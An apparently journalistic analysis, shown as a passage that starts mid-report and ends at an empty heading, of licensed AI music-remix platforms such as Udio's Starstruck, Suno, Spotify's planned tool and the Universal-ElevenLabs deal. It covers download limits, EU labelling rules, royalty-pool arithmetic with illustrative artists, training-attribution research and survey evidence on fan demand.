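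AI-music detectors look for traces that generators leave in the sound, so they need neither a watermark nor a database of known tracks. Deezer researchers Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin trained a detector that distinguished real recordings from machine-made reconstructions with 99.8% accuracy (*Detecting Music Deepfakes Is Easy but Actually Hard*, 2024). It became much less reliable after some ordinary changes to the audio and on music from generators that weren't in its training data.

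Even an error rate of 0.2% matters on a large streaming service. If musicians uploaded 90,000 human-made tracks a day, a detector with that error rate would wrongly flag about 180 of them. Detectors are also of limited use for policing fan-made versions, because they can't show whether the artist consented.

### Playing, sharing and downloading

Services disagree most about what a fan may do with a finished version.

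| | Universal and ElevenLabs | Udio's Starstruck (planned) | Spotify's tool (planned) | Suno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | not announced | inside the app only | in Spotify playlists, according to press reports | by link, on every plan |
| Downloads | not announced | none | not announced | limited by plan |
| Watermarks | not announced | in every version | not announced | promised in August 2026 |

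Music Business Worldwide, citing the Financial Times' sources, reports that Spotify is building a way to include remixes in playlists and credit plays to the original songs. Fans could then share remixes with other listeners without exporting a file. Spotify's plans may still change, since Söderström said in August that the next step would be a research preview for some users.

Suno lets users download songs, but since 3 September 2026 it has limited how many. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* gives the new rules. Free users get seven downloads in total, for personal use only. Pro subscribers, who pay $8 to $10 a month, get 20 a month, and Premier subscribers, who pay $24 to $30, get 60. Subscribers, who previously had no limit, can buy extra downloads.

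The limits also cover songs that users made before September. According to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, a song counts once even if the user downloads it in several formats or as separate stems, and unused downloads don't carry over to the next month. Listening and sharing by link remain unlimited on every plan.

Suno says in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) that the limits are meant to make it "harder for bad actors to mass-export music". They will probably stop casual bulk uploading, but Premier subscribers can still download without limit from Suno Studio, the company's production software. Premier costs $30 a month, so a fraudster who expects to earn more than that from fake streams could pay for it.

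Suno's rules for remixes are stricter. When one user reworks another's song, the result is for personal, non-commercial use only, even if the remixer pays for a subscription and downloads it properly. Fans on the ElevenLabs platform will rework commercial hits, so they are unlikely to get broader rights.

### How Udio closed its service

Universal and Udio announced on 29 October 2025 that they had settled Universal's copyright suit and would launch a subscription service in 2026 where fans could "customize, stream and share" music. Until then, Udio's existing generator would stay online as a "walled garden", or closed service, with added fingerprinting and filtering, according to Universal Music Group (2025).

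Udio stopped downloads immediately. In his notice, Sanchez called the change "a significant sacrifice" for users but said it was necessary for the new service. Udio gave subscribers on its two paid plans 1,200 extra credits, plus a one-off bonus of 1,000 that wouldn't expire. Credits let users generate more songs, so they were little use to people who wanted copies of the songs they had made.

Udio subscribers could no longer put their tracks on streaming services or use them in their own content. One wrote on Reddit that removing the download button was "absolutely unbelievable", and that people were "hurt, frustrated, and disappointed", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025). An article published on LexisNexis described an apparent exodus of paying users.

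Sanchez told users on Reddit that "we hate the fact we cannot offer downloads right now", according to VCPost's *Udio Users Scramble to Save Creations as Universal Settlement Forces Policy Shift* (2025). But over the weekend, Udio decided to let users download their existing songs for 48 hours, starting at 11 a.m. Eastern time on Monday 3 November.

Warner settled with Udio later that month and also licensed its music for the new platform. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, said Udio had taken "meaningful steps" to ensure that music on the service would be authorised and licensed, according to Music Business Worldwide's *WMG settles Udio lawsuit, strikes licensing deal for ‘next-generation’ AI music platform*. Udio's platform does not allow exports, but Warner also licensed Suno in a November settlement that let paying users keep downloading songs.

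Udio signed deals with Merlin in January 2026 and with Kobalt and Believe in April, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck*. Sony is still suing Udio.

Starstruck will have two subscription plans, each limiting how many versions a user can make per month. Sanchez told Kobalt's members that the participating artist's rights holder would own each recording. Even if an AI-generated recording has no American copyright, the app's terms could stop fans from using it elsewhere.

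In July 2026 Udio announced that BuyDRM would supply stream encryption, one of Starstruck's planned protections. Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026) reports that the system supports Google's Widevine, Apple's FairPlay and Microsoft's PlayReady. The service sends scrambled audio and approved players get a key to unscramble it, so anyone who intercepts the stream without the key can't listen to it.

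Udio now promises the new service for 2027 instead of 2026, according to Lubnina.

### Arguments over closed services

Sanchez argues that most artists and rights holders will accept the technology only in "a highly controlled ecosystem". In Music Business Worldwide's *Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on 'walled gardens' in AI music*, he says control over distribution is central to such a system. In a closed service, the company can count every play and remove a version when an artist objects.

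Closed services also keep large numbers of fan-made versions off other platforms. Soon after its 2024 launch, Udio's original generator was making about ten songs a second, or roughly 864,000 a day. That is more than nine times the roughly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks that Grainge says now reach streaming services daily. Presumably only their makers heard most of the Udio songs, but uploading even a small share would add many tracks to other platforms.

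Much of the burden falls on users, who can lose access to their own work when a licence changes or the company closes, as Udio's subscribers nearly did. They also can't post a version where their friends will hear it, though sharing is much of the reason fans make remixes. Suno's chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, has argued for "open studios, not walled gardens".

Hu blames Udio's move to a closed service for a collapse in listening there. Udio's top trending tracks get only about 100 plays a month, while Suno's top tracks regularly exceed 200,000 a month on Suno alone. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of closing the service, because Suno had two million paying subscribers by February 2026 and Udio has been giving its website less attention while it builds Starstruck. A closed Spotify tool might not have the same problem, since Spotify's 290 million paying subscribers could share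 versions with one another.

Encryption also can't stop people from recording what they hear. The player has to decrypt the music before it reaches the speakers, and software or a nearby phone can then capture it. Suno's terms forbid recording and stream ripping, but the company hasn't explained how it would catch violators.

When Music Business Worldwide's interviewer raised the music industry's failed attempts to copy-protect CDs, Sanchez replied that Udio was making "the best effort at control" and that platforms could take down unwanted copies. Copying songs by recording them is slow, so a closed service should prevent most mass uploading. It does much less to stop a single embarrassing clip, because if a fan gets Joel Marsh's voice to sing something vile, one phone recording is enough to spread it.

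Sanchez has not ruled out exports in "two years, five years", if everyone involved agrees. He suggested that DJs and producers might use high-quality versions elsewhere, under tight control.

The ElevenLabs platform will probably start as a closed service too. Universal required one from Udio, and Universal's chief digital officer, Michael Nash, has cited Suno's lack of interest in one as an issue in the companies' litigation. But Udio negotiated while Universal was suing it, so ElevenLabs may have been in a better position to ask for downloads.

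### AI labels and the EU's marking rules

Streaming services have begun telling listeners when AI made a song. Deezer has labelled albums containing fully AI-generated tracks since June 2025. YouTube Music introduced labels in October 2026, according to Kommersant's *YouTube Music ввел маркировку для ИИ-песен* (2026) ("YouTube Music has introduced labels for AI songs"). The label appears on the player page, and listeners can click it to see how much AI contributed. It covers songs that AI largely created or significantly changed, for example by supplying the vocals. Songs with minimal AI use may go unlabelled. YouTube Music relies on information from its music partners and its own checks.

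In August Spotify announced plans to label AI artists' profiles from the autumn, according to BFM.ru's *Spotify начнет маркировать профили ИИ-артистов осенью* ("Spotify will start labelling AI artists' profiles in the autumn"). Listeners wouldn't learn much about fan-made versions from a profile label. A fan's dance version of Vale's "Salt Road" isn't by an AI artist, and labelling Vale's own profile would be misleading, so Spotify would need to label individual tracks.

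Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output in a form that software can detect. A watermark could do this without listeners noticing it. Separately, companies that use such systems must disclose deepfakes of real people, places or events, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

An amendment in July 2026 changed only some of the Act's deadlines. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council of the EU adopted it on 29 June, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me*. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output. Providers of newer systems have had to comply since 2 August, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. The duty to disclose deepfakes also took effect on 2 August, with no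 grace period, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*.

ElevenLabs will therefore have to mark generated audio in the EU from the day the platform launches, even if the platform runs on one of its older models. The Act exempts standard editing that doesn't substantially alter the input. An ordinary mashup of two recordings may qualify, but a generated cover almost certainly won't. The European Commission has published a voluntary code of practice with steps for complying, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

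The singer's consent doesn't remove these duties. The Next Web points out that Universal's licence deals with copyright but doesn't settle the labelling question. Even if Marsh agrees to a synthetic version of his voice, listeners could mistake it for a real performance.

It is less clear when fans themselves must disclose a deepfake. The Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who shares a Marsh version with friends probably doesn't have to label it, but a professional influencer who posts the same track probably does. For obviously creative works, the Act allows a lighter disclosure that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment, so a note beside the song could be enough.

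## How artists and songwriters are paid

In their joint announcement, Universal Music Group and ElevenLabs promised artists and songwriters fair compensation but have not published a formula. The closest guides to how payment might work are an earlier ElevenLabs licence, Udio's agreement with Universal and Spotify's plans for its remix tool. Each uses a different measure of an artist's contribution.

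Streaming services usually pay from a royalty pool, a sum that a service sets aside from its income and divides among rights holders. At least one AI licence works this way too. The formula is simple:

payment = pool × own weight / total weight

The weight can be the number of songs, the number of plays or anything else the contract specifies. Suppose 50,000 subscribers each contribute $5 a month to a pool of $250,000. If the service counts works used in training, an artist who supplied 12 of 60,000 gets $250,000 × 12 / 60,000 = $50. If it counts plays of fan-made versions, and her songs account for 2% of them, she gets $5,000, which is 100 times as much from the same pool.

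### Counting works used in training

In an email obtained by Billboard, Kobalt promised participants in its 2025 licence with ElevenLabs a "pro-rata share of a royalty pool". Each participant's share depends on how many of their works ElevenLabs used to train its model, relative to everyone else's. A source close to the deal said the share also depends on how popular the songs are on other digital platforms, but wouldn't say how Kobalt measures popularity, so outsiders can't reproduce the calculation. Merlin's licence for recordings reportedly has a similar payment structure.

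Popularity could matter more than the number of songs. Suppose the average song in the pool has a weight of 1, so the total is still 60,000. A songwriter whose 12 songs each have a weight of 8 would get $400, and one whose 12 songs each have a weight of 0.1 would get $5. These weights are invented, and Kobalt's may vary much less.

With a count of works, both sides can check a list of songs without estimating how much any of them influenced the music. Counting also pays musicians whom fans never choose by name, such as the house producers whose records were used to train a model to turn "Salt Road" into dance music. On its own, though, it would suit a fan platform badly, because a song that fans remade 100,000 times would earn no more than an equally popular song that nobody remade.

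It isn't clear whether ElevenLabs still uses this formula. In April 2026 the company relaunched ElevenMusic, and users can now change the genre or tempo of songs by artists on the app. ElevenMusic is the closest thing ElevenLabs has to the planned Universal platform. Billboard reported that the company advertised a "direct path to monetization" but didn't explain how the payments work.

### Paying for training and for each version

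A source close to Udio's agreement with Universal told Billboard that participating artists and writers would receive money both for training the model and for what it produces, which fits Lubnina's account. The amounts are secret. Stuff (2025) pointed out that the companies settled privately, so the public doesn't know how Udio will calculate artists' pay. The Music Artists Coalition has asked what percentages will go to the artist, the label and the AI company, according to MusicRadar.

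Udio could split the money into two pools. If it put $50,000 of the $250,000 into a pool for training and $200,000 into a pool for fan-made versions, the artist with 12 of the 60,000 training works and 2% of the versions would get $10 for training and $4,000 for the versions.

Udio could instead pay a fixed fee per version. This would make artists' income easier to predict, but it is risky for a company that charges a flat subscription. At 10 cents a version, the fees for a subscriber who pays $10 a month and makes 100 versions would take the whole subscription and leave nothing for computing. The monthly limits on Starstruck's two plans would cap that cost, though Udio may have set them for other reasons.

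Paying per version also differs from paying per play. A fan who makes 30 drafts before she likes one would trigger 30 payments, even if nobody plays the other 29 again. A version that thousands of users play would trigger only one payment, unless Udio also pays for plays.

### Crediting plays to the original song

Music Business Worldwide, citing the Financial Times, reports that Spotify plans to pay royalties from fan-made remixes to the artists behind the original songs, and to count plays of the remixes towards those songs in its charts. The newspaper's sources cautioned that the price, $4 to $5 a month on top of a subscription, wasn't final.

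Spotify's finance chief, Christian Luiga, has since given slightly more detail about the payments. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Spotify-CFO deutet Problem bei KI-Remix-Tool an* ("Spotify's CFO hints at a problem with the AI remix tool"), reports that remix streams will earn money from the pool as streams of any other song do. Luiga said Spotify wants to make extra money from the feature while preserving profit margins. The problem in the headline is that too few artists have opted in to justify a launch.

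The pool Luiga referred to already exists. Musikindustrin (2025) quotes Spotify as saying it has a separate pool for each country, funded by subscriptions and music advertising there. Spotify then divides the money according to each rights holder's share of streams.

Crediting the original could also help artists meet Spotify's minimum for royalties. Spotify pays royalties on a track only if it had at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. If 500 fans each made a version of "Salt Road" and each version got 200 plays, Vale would earn nothing from them if Spotify treated them as separate tracks. If Spotify added all 100,000 plays to the original for royalties as well as charts, they would all count toward her royalties. The press reports don't explain how the threshold will apply.

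They also don't specify how a second singer would be paid. One of the Financial Times' examples was a song reworked to sound as if a different artist were covering it. Joel Marsh would get nothing for lending his voice to "Salt Road" if all the royalties went to the original artist, so he would have little reason to agree. Spotify presumably plans to pay him somehow, but it hasn't announced any such payment.

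### Dividing a mashup's income

None of these companies has published a rule for sharing the money from a mashup. Suppose a fan puts Vale's vocal from "Salt Road" over the backing of a Joel Marsh single, and the mashup earns $1,000. The simplest rule would give each song $500.

A service could instead measure how much of each song the fan used. If the mashup lasts 180 seconds, with Marsh's backing throughout and Vale's vocal for 120 seconds, the two parts add up to 300 seconds. Vale's song would get 40%, or $400, and Marsh's $600. Marsh's label would probably like this rule, while Vale's could object that people listen to the mashup for the singing. Equal shares are cruder but much easier to explain, and they prevent users from shifting money between artists by lengthening an introduction.

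Each song's share then has to cover both a recording and a composition. In streaming, publishers and songwriters typically get about 25% of royalties and the recording side gets 75%, according to Music Business Worldwide. Kobalt's licence with ElevenLabs sets a roughly equal split. It also has a "most favoured nation" clause, which automatically raises Kobalt's terms if ElevenLabs offers a recording company better ones.

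Music Business Worldwide pointed out that this clause could make ElevenLabs less attractive to big labels that want a larger share than publishers get. Universal still signed, so it may have accepted an equal split, or the clause may not apply to the fan platform, which is separate from the product Kobalt licensed.

### What reaches the artist

Services mostly pay companies, which then pay musicians. According to Musikindustrin, Spotify says it doesn't know what is in artists' contracts with their labels, so it can't explain why a particular payment was large or small.

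Suppose Vale wrote "Salt Road" alone. Her label pays her 20% of what it receives for the recording, and her publisher pays her 80% of what it receives for the composition. The table shows how her song's $500 from the mashup is split.

| | 75% recording, 25% composition | Equal halves |
|---|---|---|
| Label receives | $375 | $250 |
| Publisher receives | $125 | $250 |
| Vale's royalty as singer | $75 | $50 |
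| Vale's royalty as songwriter | $100 | $200 |
| **Vale's total** | **$175** | **$250** |
| **Label and publisher keep** | **$325** | **$250** |

Vale earns more under equal halves because her publisher pays her a much larger share of what it collects than her label does. A singer who doesn't write songs would lose $25. If Universal owned both the label and the publisher, it would collect the whole $500 either way but keep $75 less under equal halves, so even then it would have some reason to prefer the usual streaming split.

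Real contracts vary. An independent musician who uses a distributor may keep most of the recording income, while a singer on an old contract may get well under 20%. A co-writer would take part of the $100. Labels commonly keep an artist's royalties until they have recovered her advance, the money they paid her up front. If Vale still owed part of hers, the label would keep the $75, and she would receive $100 from a mashup that earned $1,000.

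### Whether a fan's remix raises the artist's share

Söderström's claim that a fan's remix "actually increases the share of the streaming pool that you get" is wrong if taken literally, because a remix doesn't change that share until somebody plays it. Even then, the effect depends on what listeners would have played instead.

Suppose Spotify's pool in one country is $1 million a month, listeners play 100 million tracks, and Vale's songs account for 1 million of those plays. For simplicity, suppose also that she receives all of her songs' royalties and that no other artist has fan-made versions. The table shows what happens if fan-made versions of her songs then get 100,000 plays.

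| What listeners do | Pool | Plays of Vale's songs and versions | All plays | Vale gets | Everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool exists | $1,000,000 | 1.0m | 100.0m | $10,000 | $990,000 |
| Play versions instead of her originals | $1,000,000 | 1.0m | 100.0m | $10,000 | $990,000 |
| Play versions instead of other artists | $1,000,000 | 1.1m | 100.0m | $11,000 | $989,000 |
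| Play versions on top of their usual listening | $1,000,000 | 1.1m | 100.1m | $10,989 | $989,011 |
| Play versions instead of other artists, and add $30,000 to the pool | $1,030,000 | 1.1m | 100.0m | $11,330 | $1,018,670 |

If fans play a dance version of "Salt Road" instead of the original, Vale gains nothing. This is probably common, since the people most likely to remake a song already play it a lot.

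If the versions replace other artists' songs, Söderström is right that her share rises, but her entire $1,000 gain comes from other artists' royalties. When fans spend extra time listening, her entire $989 gain also comes from other people's royalties, because subscribers pay a flat monthly price and more plays mean less money per play.

The effect can't benefit every artist at once, because they share a fixed pool of money. If fan-made versions raised everybody's plays by 10%, every artist's share would stay the same and nobody would earn more. CREATe, a copyright research centre, describes a similar case. When Spotify introduced its 1,000-stream minimum, the company said the change would move money between artists without changing the total.

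New subscription money changes the result. In the last row, Spotify would add $30,000 if 10,000 people paid $4.50 each for the tool and two-thirds of that went to the pool. Vale gains $1,330, and everyone else gains too, because the pool grows by more than she gains.

Artists who don't take part can earn less. Suppose participating artists together get 20% of plays, and fan-made versions raise this to 22%. The other artists' share of the pool then falls from 80% to 78%, so they break even only if the pool grows by about 2.6% (80/78 − 1), or $25,600. With $30,000 of new money, they would gain $3,400 between them, but if half as many people bought the tool, they would lose $8,300.

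All of this assumes that Spotify puts the extra money into the general pool. It could set up a separate pool for participating artists, which would seem fairer to those who took the risk of joining. But if remix plays also earned money from the general pool, as Luiga said they would, artists who refused to take part could lose royalties from that pool and get none of the extra money. Luiga hasn't said how Spotify will divide the extra money.

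Söderström's argument is strongest for fans who currently listen elsewhere. Hypebot notes that fan-made versions already circulate widely online, often without payment to the original creators. If a fan switches from an unlicensed sped-up copy of "Salt Road" on another site to a licensed one on Spotify, Vale earns something from listening that used to earn her nothing. But the money still comes from the existing pool unless that fan also pays more.

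His argument doesn't apply to the ElevenLabs platform, which will be new and have no existing pool of streaming royalties to redistribute. Artists' income from it will depend mostly on how many people pay for it and how much of that money ElevenLabs keeps.

### How attribution works

A fan platform records which song a user picks, so it can pay for that song without complex analysis. Paying for the recordings used in training is much harder. When a fan turns "Salt Road" into house music, thousands of other recordings may have shaped the drums and bass. Attribution methods try to estimate how much each one contributed.

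The most direct test of how much an artist's songs contributed to a finished track is to remove them from the training data and train the model again. If the new model gives the track a much lower probability, those songs probably contributed a lot. But a service with 10,000 artists would have to train 10,000 more models, which would be far too expensive.

Many influence methods therefore use an approximation that needs only one trained model. The software calculates the direction in which training on a given song would move the model's parameters, and the direction that would make the generated track more likely. If the two directions are similar, the song gets a high score. Developers have to simplify the calculation further to run it on a large model.

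Other methods score training songs by how closely they resemble the finished music. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, the October 2026 study whose model logs its inputs, cites research in which such rankings largely agreed with listeners' judgments. These methods work on music from any generator, which is a great practical advantage, but the study explains that resemblance alone can't show how a particular training work influenced the result. If two bands sound alike and the model trained on only one of them, the other might score just as highly in a search of a wider catalogue. If the model trained on both, they could still get similar scores even if it had learned nearly everything from one.

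Logging inputs is the most reliable approach, but it covers only the music a model receives when it makes a particular track. It would identify "Salt Road" with certainty but leave out the house producers. Modrzejewski and colleagues caution that even a full record of inputs and an audit of the outputs for copied training tracks don't fully account for training influence or what creators are owed.

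### How accurate the estimates are

Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, compared four influence methods on a model that generates piano music as notes. They used an existing benchmark, for which researchers had retrained the model on many random subsets of its data. A good method should predict how each retrained model behaves. The benchmark scores the predictions by correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The best method, TRAK, scored 0.318, and the others scored 0.149, 0.112 and 0.089.

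Those scores are well above zero, so the methods detect something, but the scores would be too low to base royalty payments on. The piano model is also an easy case, because its training data consists of exact notes rather than sound.

Han and colleagues next tested an audio model that would have taken too much computation to retrain, so they looked for signs of failure in the scores themselves. In several sets of scores, nearly the same training tracks ranked highest whatever the model had generated. A service that relied on such scores would pay nearly the same artists whether its users made folk songs or techno.

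The check for this failure seems useful. On the piano model, Han and colleagues' warning signs ranked the four methods in the same order as the retraining benchmark did. A random ordering of four methods would match one time in 24, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive.

They also found that resemblance methods differ in which musical features they pick up. Payments based on a score that mostly reflects instrument tone could go to different people than payments based on one that mostly reflects harmony. Accuracy tests alone can't determine which method to use, because the choice depends partly on what deserves payment.

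### Whether attribution is good enough for royalties

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, asked how precise attribution would have to be before musicians should accept royalties based on it. They scored whole catalogues instead of individual songs, since a catalogue usually has one payee. Their method starts from a quantity they call informativeness:

informativeness = covariance of measured and true contribution / variance of measured contribution

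If the score's informativeness is 1, a difference in the measured score corresponds, on average, to an equal difference in the artist's true contribution. If it is 0, the score provides no information about that contribution. The recommended royalty rate, which is kept between 0 and 1, is the informativeness divided by a measure of how strongly the artist dislikes unpredictable income. The platform pays the rest as a fixed fee.

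To measure true contributions, Zhang and colleagues trained an audio generator on the catalogues of 22 artists, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time. They examined 200 generated tracks with two attribution methods, EKFAC and D-TRAK. At most one of the 22 catalogues passed the threshold at which royalties would work better than a fixed fee. In a second experiment, with a model that generates notes instead of sound, none of 100 artists passed.

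The typical audio catalogue had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.05, so random error in the score varied about 20 times as much as the true contribution. If the errors follow a bell curve, informativeness equals the ratio divided by one plus the ratio, or about 0.048 in this case. For an artist with a risk-aversion number of 2, the recommended royalty rate is 2.4%. If the ratio rose to 1, the rate would be 25%. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the ratio must increase 25- to 40-fold to bring half the benefit of perfect attribution.

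The two audio methods ranked contributions about equally well, but their scores differed by a factor of roughly 1,000. A fixed pool would cancel an error that inflated every artist's score by the same factor, since the error would appear in both the artist's weight and the total, but it wouldn't cancel errors that vary from artist to artist.

It also wouldn't help with scores that move the wrong way. For six of the 22 catalogues under EKFAC and three under D-TRAK, measured scores tended to fall as true contributions rose. Under a royalty contract, those artists would earn least from the tracks they had contributed to most. Only one catalogue, of 31 classical tracks, passed the threshold, and only under D-TRAK. EKFAC gave a classical catalogue of the same size scores of the opposite sign, so the choice of software could decide whether such an artist gets any royalties.

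Zhang and colleagues tested small catalogues of openly licensed music. Commercial results could differ, and if they do, I expect them to be worse, because each artist makes up a smaller part of a larger training set.

 Commercial models learn from millions of songs, so removing one catalogue would change them very little, and a small effect is harder to measure.

The recommended rates also depend on a value judgment, because Zhang and colleagues' formula assumes that matching pay to contribution is valuable in itself. Without that assumption, their model implies that a platform interested only in profit should pay fixed fees no matter how good attribution becomes, because musicians want compensation for the risk of royalties. Better attribution software alone may therefore not persuade companies to pay royalties for training.

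A drawback of a fixed fee for artists is that it doesn't grow if the service succeeds. But the experiments are evidence only against royalties that depend on attribution scores. A service can still share a percentage of its revenue by counting training works, as Kobalt's licence does, or by counting plays of fan-made versions.

Some organisations are using attribution anyway. STIM, the Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters, offers a licence for AI training that relies on software from the start-up Sureel to calculate how much each work influenced a model's output. Udio seems less likely to use attribution, because Sanchez told Kobalt's members it might be impossible.

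If ElevenLabs used attribution scores, artists would need a way to check them. Zhang and colleagues show that musicians who misjudge how accurately a platform can measure their work may put in too much effort or leave when staying would have been profitable. They recommend that platforms disclose the accuracy of their scores for each catalogue. They also want an auditor, a collecting society or a regulator to oversee the calculation, because artists who could adjust their own scores would profit from making their income look steadier than it is.

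## Whether fans want to remake songs, and what earlier services showed

Artists will earn little from the platform unless enough people use it, however Universal Music Group and ElevenLabs split the money. Many fans might enjoy remaking a song but be unwilling to pay for it, and others might pay but not want to hear anyone else's versions. Most published surveys are about songs that AI generates from scratch, so they give only indirect evidence of whether fans would pay to remake songs or listen to other people's remakes.

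### Surveys about AI music

Lubnina cites a poll in which 40% of Generation Z respondents (born roughly between 1997 and 2012) in the United States and Britain said AI music has no place on streaming services. She names the pollster as Milton Partners, which may be a misspelling of Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy. Her column doesn't give the poll's sample size, date, sponsor or exact question, so the figure is weak evidence on its own.

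Better-documented surveys also find a lot of dislike. Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer, and *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) gave the results on 17 November. Of the 6,672 respondents who use streaming services, 41% would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. But 61% would listen to it at least once out of curiosity, down from 66% a year earlier. *Deezer-Studie* ("Deezer study"; Schwarzkopp, 2026) adds that 43% would skip such songs. Some people evidently want both to try AI music and to be able to turn it off. Deezer sells software that detects AI music, so it benefits if listeners want labels and filters.

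Attitudes vary by country and can change quickly. In the United States, the share of respondents who consider AI a valuable tool for musicians fell 17 points in a year, to 37%. In Brazil, the share was 61%.

Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026) reports that 44% of Americans surveyed in September 2025 were less interested in music if generative AI had helped make it, while 24% were more interested. The remaining third or so were neither. Interest had fallen since May.

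None of these surveys asked whether people would like to remake a favourite song, and the reasons people give for disliking AI music don't all apply to remakes. In a March 2026 survey by the marketing company MAX, published on Business Wire, respondents imagined learning that AI had made a song they liked. The most common reaction was disappointment that there was no human artist, and feeling deceived. More than a third of Generation Z respondents said they would stop liking the song, compared with 15% of Generation X and baby boomers. A fan who turns Mara Vale's "Salt Road" into a dance track hasn't been deceived, and the song still has a human artist, who has agreed to remakes.

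Other objections could also apply to fans' remakes. In Germany, 57% of the Ipsos respondents said it would be unacceptable for their favourite acts to use a voice that wasn't their own. The question was about artists' releases, not fans' experiments, but the result suggests that synthetic vocals will be harder to sell than remixes.

People also don't always behave as they say they will. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) summarises three studies by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe. When asked in general terms, 88% of consumers preferred music made by humans. But within 60 seconds of hearing an AI-generated song, people rated it as highly as those who heard it labelled as human-made. They were still 15–25% less willing to endorse AI music they enjoyed. If fans feel the same embarrassment about remakes, they may enjoy them alone and share few of them. That would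 matter more for Spotify's playlists than for an app that people use privately.

### How many people make their own versions

The best evidence that people like altered versions of familiar songs predates generative AI. Fans have posted sped-up and slowed-down recordings online since the early 2000s, and TikTok made them mainstream. Pex, a company that identifies music on the internet, estimated that about 38% of songs on TikTok in 2023 had an altered speed or pitch, up from about 25% the year before. Some users probably altered songs to get past copyright filters, so the figure overstates how many did it for the sound.

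In late 2022, TikTok users set a sped-up version of Lady Gaga's "Bloody Mary" to a dance from the Netflix series *Wednesday*. The song was an eleven-year-old album track, and her label, which Universal owns, began promoting it to radio stations. A few months later, a sped-up version helped Miguel's 2010 song "Sure Thing" climb higher in the American charts than it had when it was new. Labels now often release sped-up versions themselves.

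These successes are better evidence that people like hearing altered songs than that they want to make them. One person speeds up a song, and then thousands of others use that version in their own videos, most of them without ever editing any music. The versions also spread because anyone could reuse them on a huge public platform, which a closed service would prevent.

YPulse's *Gen Z’s Real Relationship with AI Music* (2026) reports that only a small minority of Generation Z have used AI to create their own songs, though the number could grow, and that much of their exposure to AI music is passive. YPulse studies young consumers, and its music surveys in May covered 1,500 people aged 13 to 39 in the United States and Canada and 2,500 in western Europe. YPulse also says that humorous AI formats are outlasting serious ones on social media. This is mildly encouraging for a service built on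 famous songs, because a humorous remake needs listeners who recognise the original, but artists may not like their songs being used for jokes.

Genre may be a better guide than age to who will use the platform. MAX found that interest in making music with AI depended heavily on genre and was strongest among fans of regional Latin styles such as salsa, banda and cumbia. A catalogue of mainly English-language pop could fail to attract some of the most interested fans.

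In June 2026, Deezer launched Remix Lab, a similar service that does not use AI. *Deezer launches a remix tool that does not use AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that fans can remix songs with the artist's consent, using editing tools in the app. Artists receive royalties on every stream of the remixes. Usage figures from Remix Lab would be unusually informative because they would measure interest in remaking songs separately from feelings about AI.

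### Grimes's voice and YouTube's Dream Track

In April 2023 the Canadian musician Grimes invited anyone to use her voice in AI-generated songs and offered to split the royalties equally on any successful ones. She could do this easily because she had no record label at the time. She reserved the right to take down songs with "toxic" lyrics. Her team released Elf.Tech, a program that converts a user's singing into her voice, and the distributor TuneCore soon began putting approved songs on streaming services.

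Her partners reported early on that people had used the software about 15,000 times and finished 300 songs, or one song for every 50 uses. Most people seem to have wanted to play with the voice rather than release anything. The best-known result was "Cold Touch", by the Australian producer Kito, who was already a professional. None of the songs became a big hit. CreateSafe, the company behind Elf.Tech, went on to build a broader set of AI tools for musicians.

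Grimes let people use her voice in new songs but didn't offer her existing recordings for remixing, so her experiment is more useful as a guide to "personalized vocal experiences" than to remixes. It also depended on one enthusiastic artist with full control of her rights, and few stars on major labels are in that position.

YouTube's Dream Track, which began in November 2023, had more famous singers and tighter limits. Nine artists took part, including Charli XCX, John Legend, Sia and T-Pain. A user typed an idea and chose a singer, and Google's music model Lyria produced a soundtrack of up to 30 seconds for a short video, with lyrics sung in an imitation of that singer's voice. YouTube opened the test to only about 100 American creators.

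Dream Track's singing feature never grew much. In June 2024 YouTube told the Financial Times that it wasn't looking to expand Dream Track and was discussing other experiments with labels. It later reused the name for a tool that made instrumental backing tracks. In November 2024 YouTube let a group of creators choose from a list of eligible songs and describe a new style, and the software produced a 30-second reworking that credited the original. ElevenLabs plans something close to this, but with longer reworkings.

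YouTube doesn't appear to have published figures on how popular any of this was. It may have decided not to expand because demand was weak, but the cost of licences or artists' reluctance would explain the decision just as well. Spotify, after all, is having trouble signing artists two years later.

### Klay

Klay, a start-up whose partnership with Universal was announced in October 2024, should by now have been the best test of demand. It planned at the time to release a product within months, according to Techyes' *Universal Music partners with AI company building an ‘ethical’ music generator* (2024). In November 2025 it announced licences from the recording and publishing arms of Universal, Sony and Warner. Klay says it trains its model entirely on licensed music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Sony and Warner strike licensing deals with new AI music platform*.

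*Major Music Labels Strike Deals With New AI Streaming Service* (Shaw, 2025) describes Klay, a service that would combine ordinary streaming with AI tools for remaking songs. Because all three major labels have signed deals with Klay, it could in principle offer mashups across their catalogues.

Klay's service had apparently not opened by September 2026. Warner's Robert Kyncl wrote that month that income would come as partners including Spotify, Udio and Klay launch their tools for fans, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to* (2026). Klay therefore has no known usage figures, and its delay of nearly two years suggests that licences from the major labels aren't enough to get such a service running quickly.

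### Whether fans will pay

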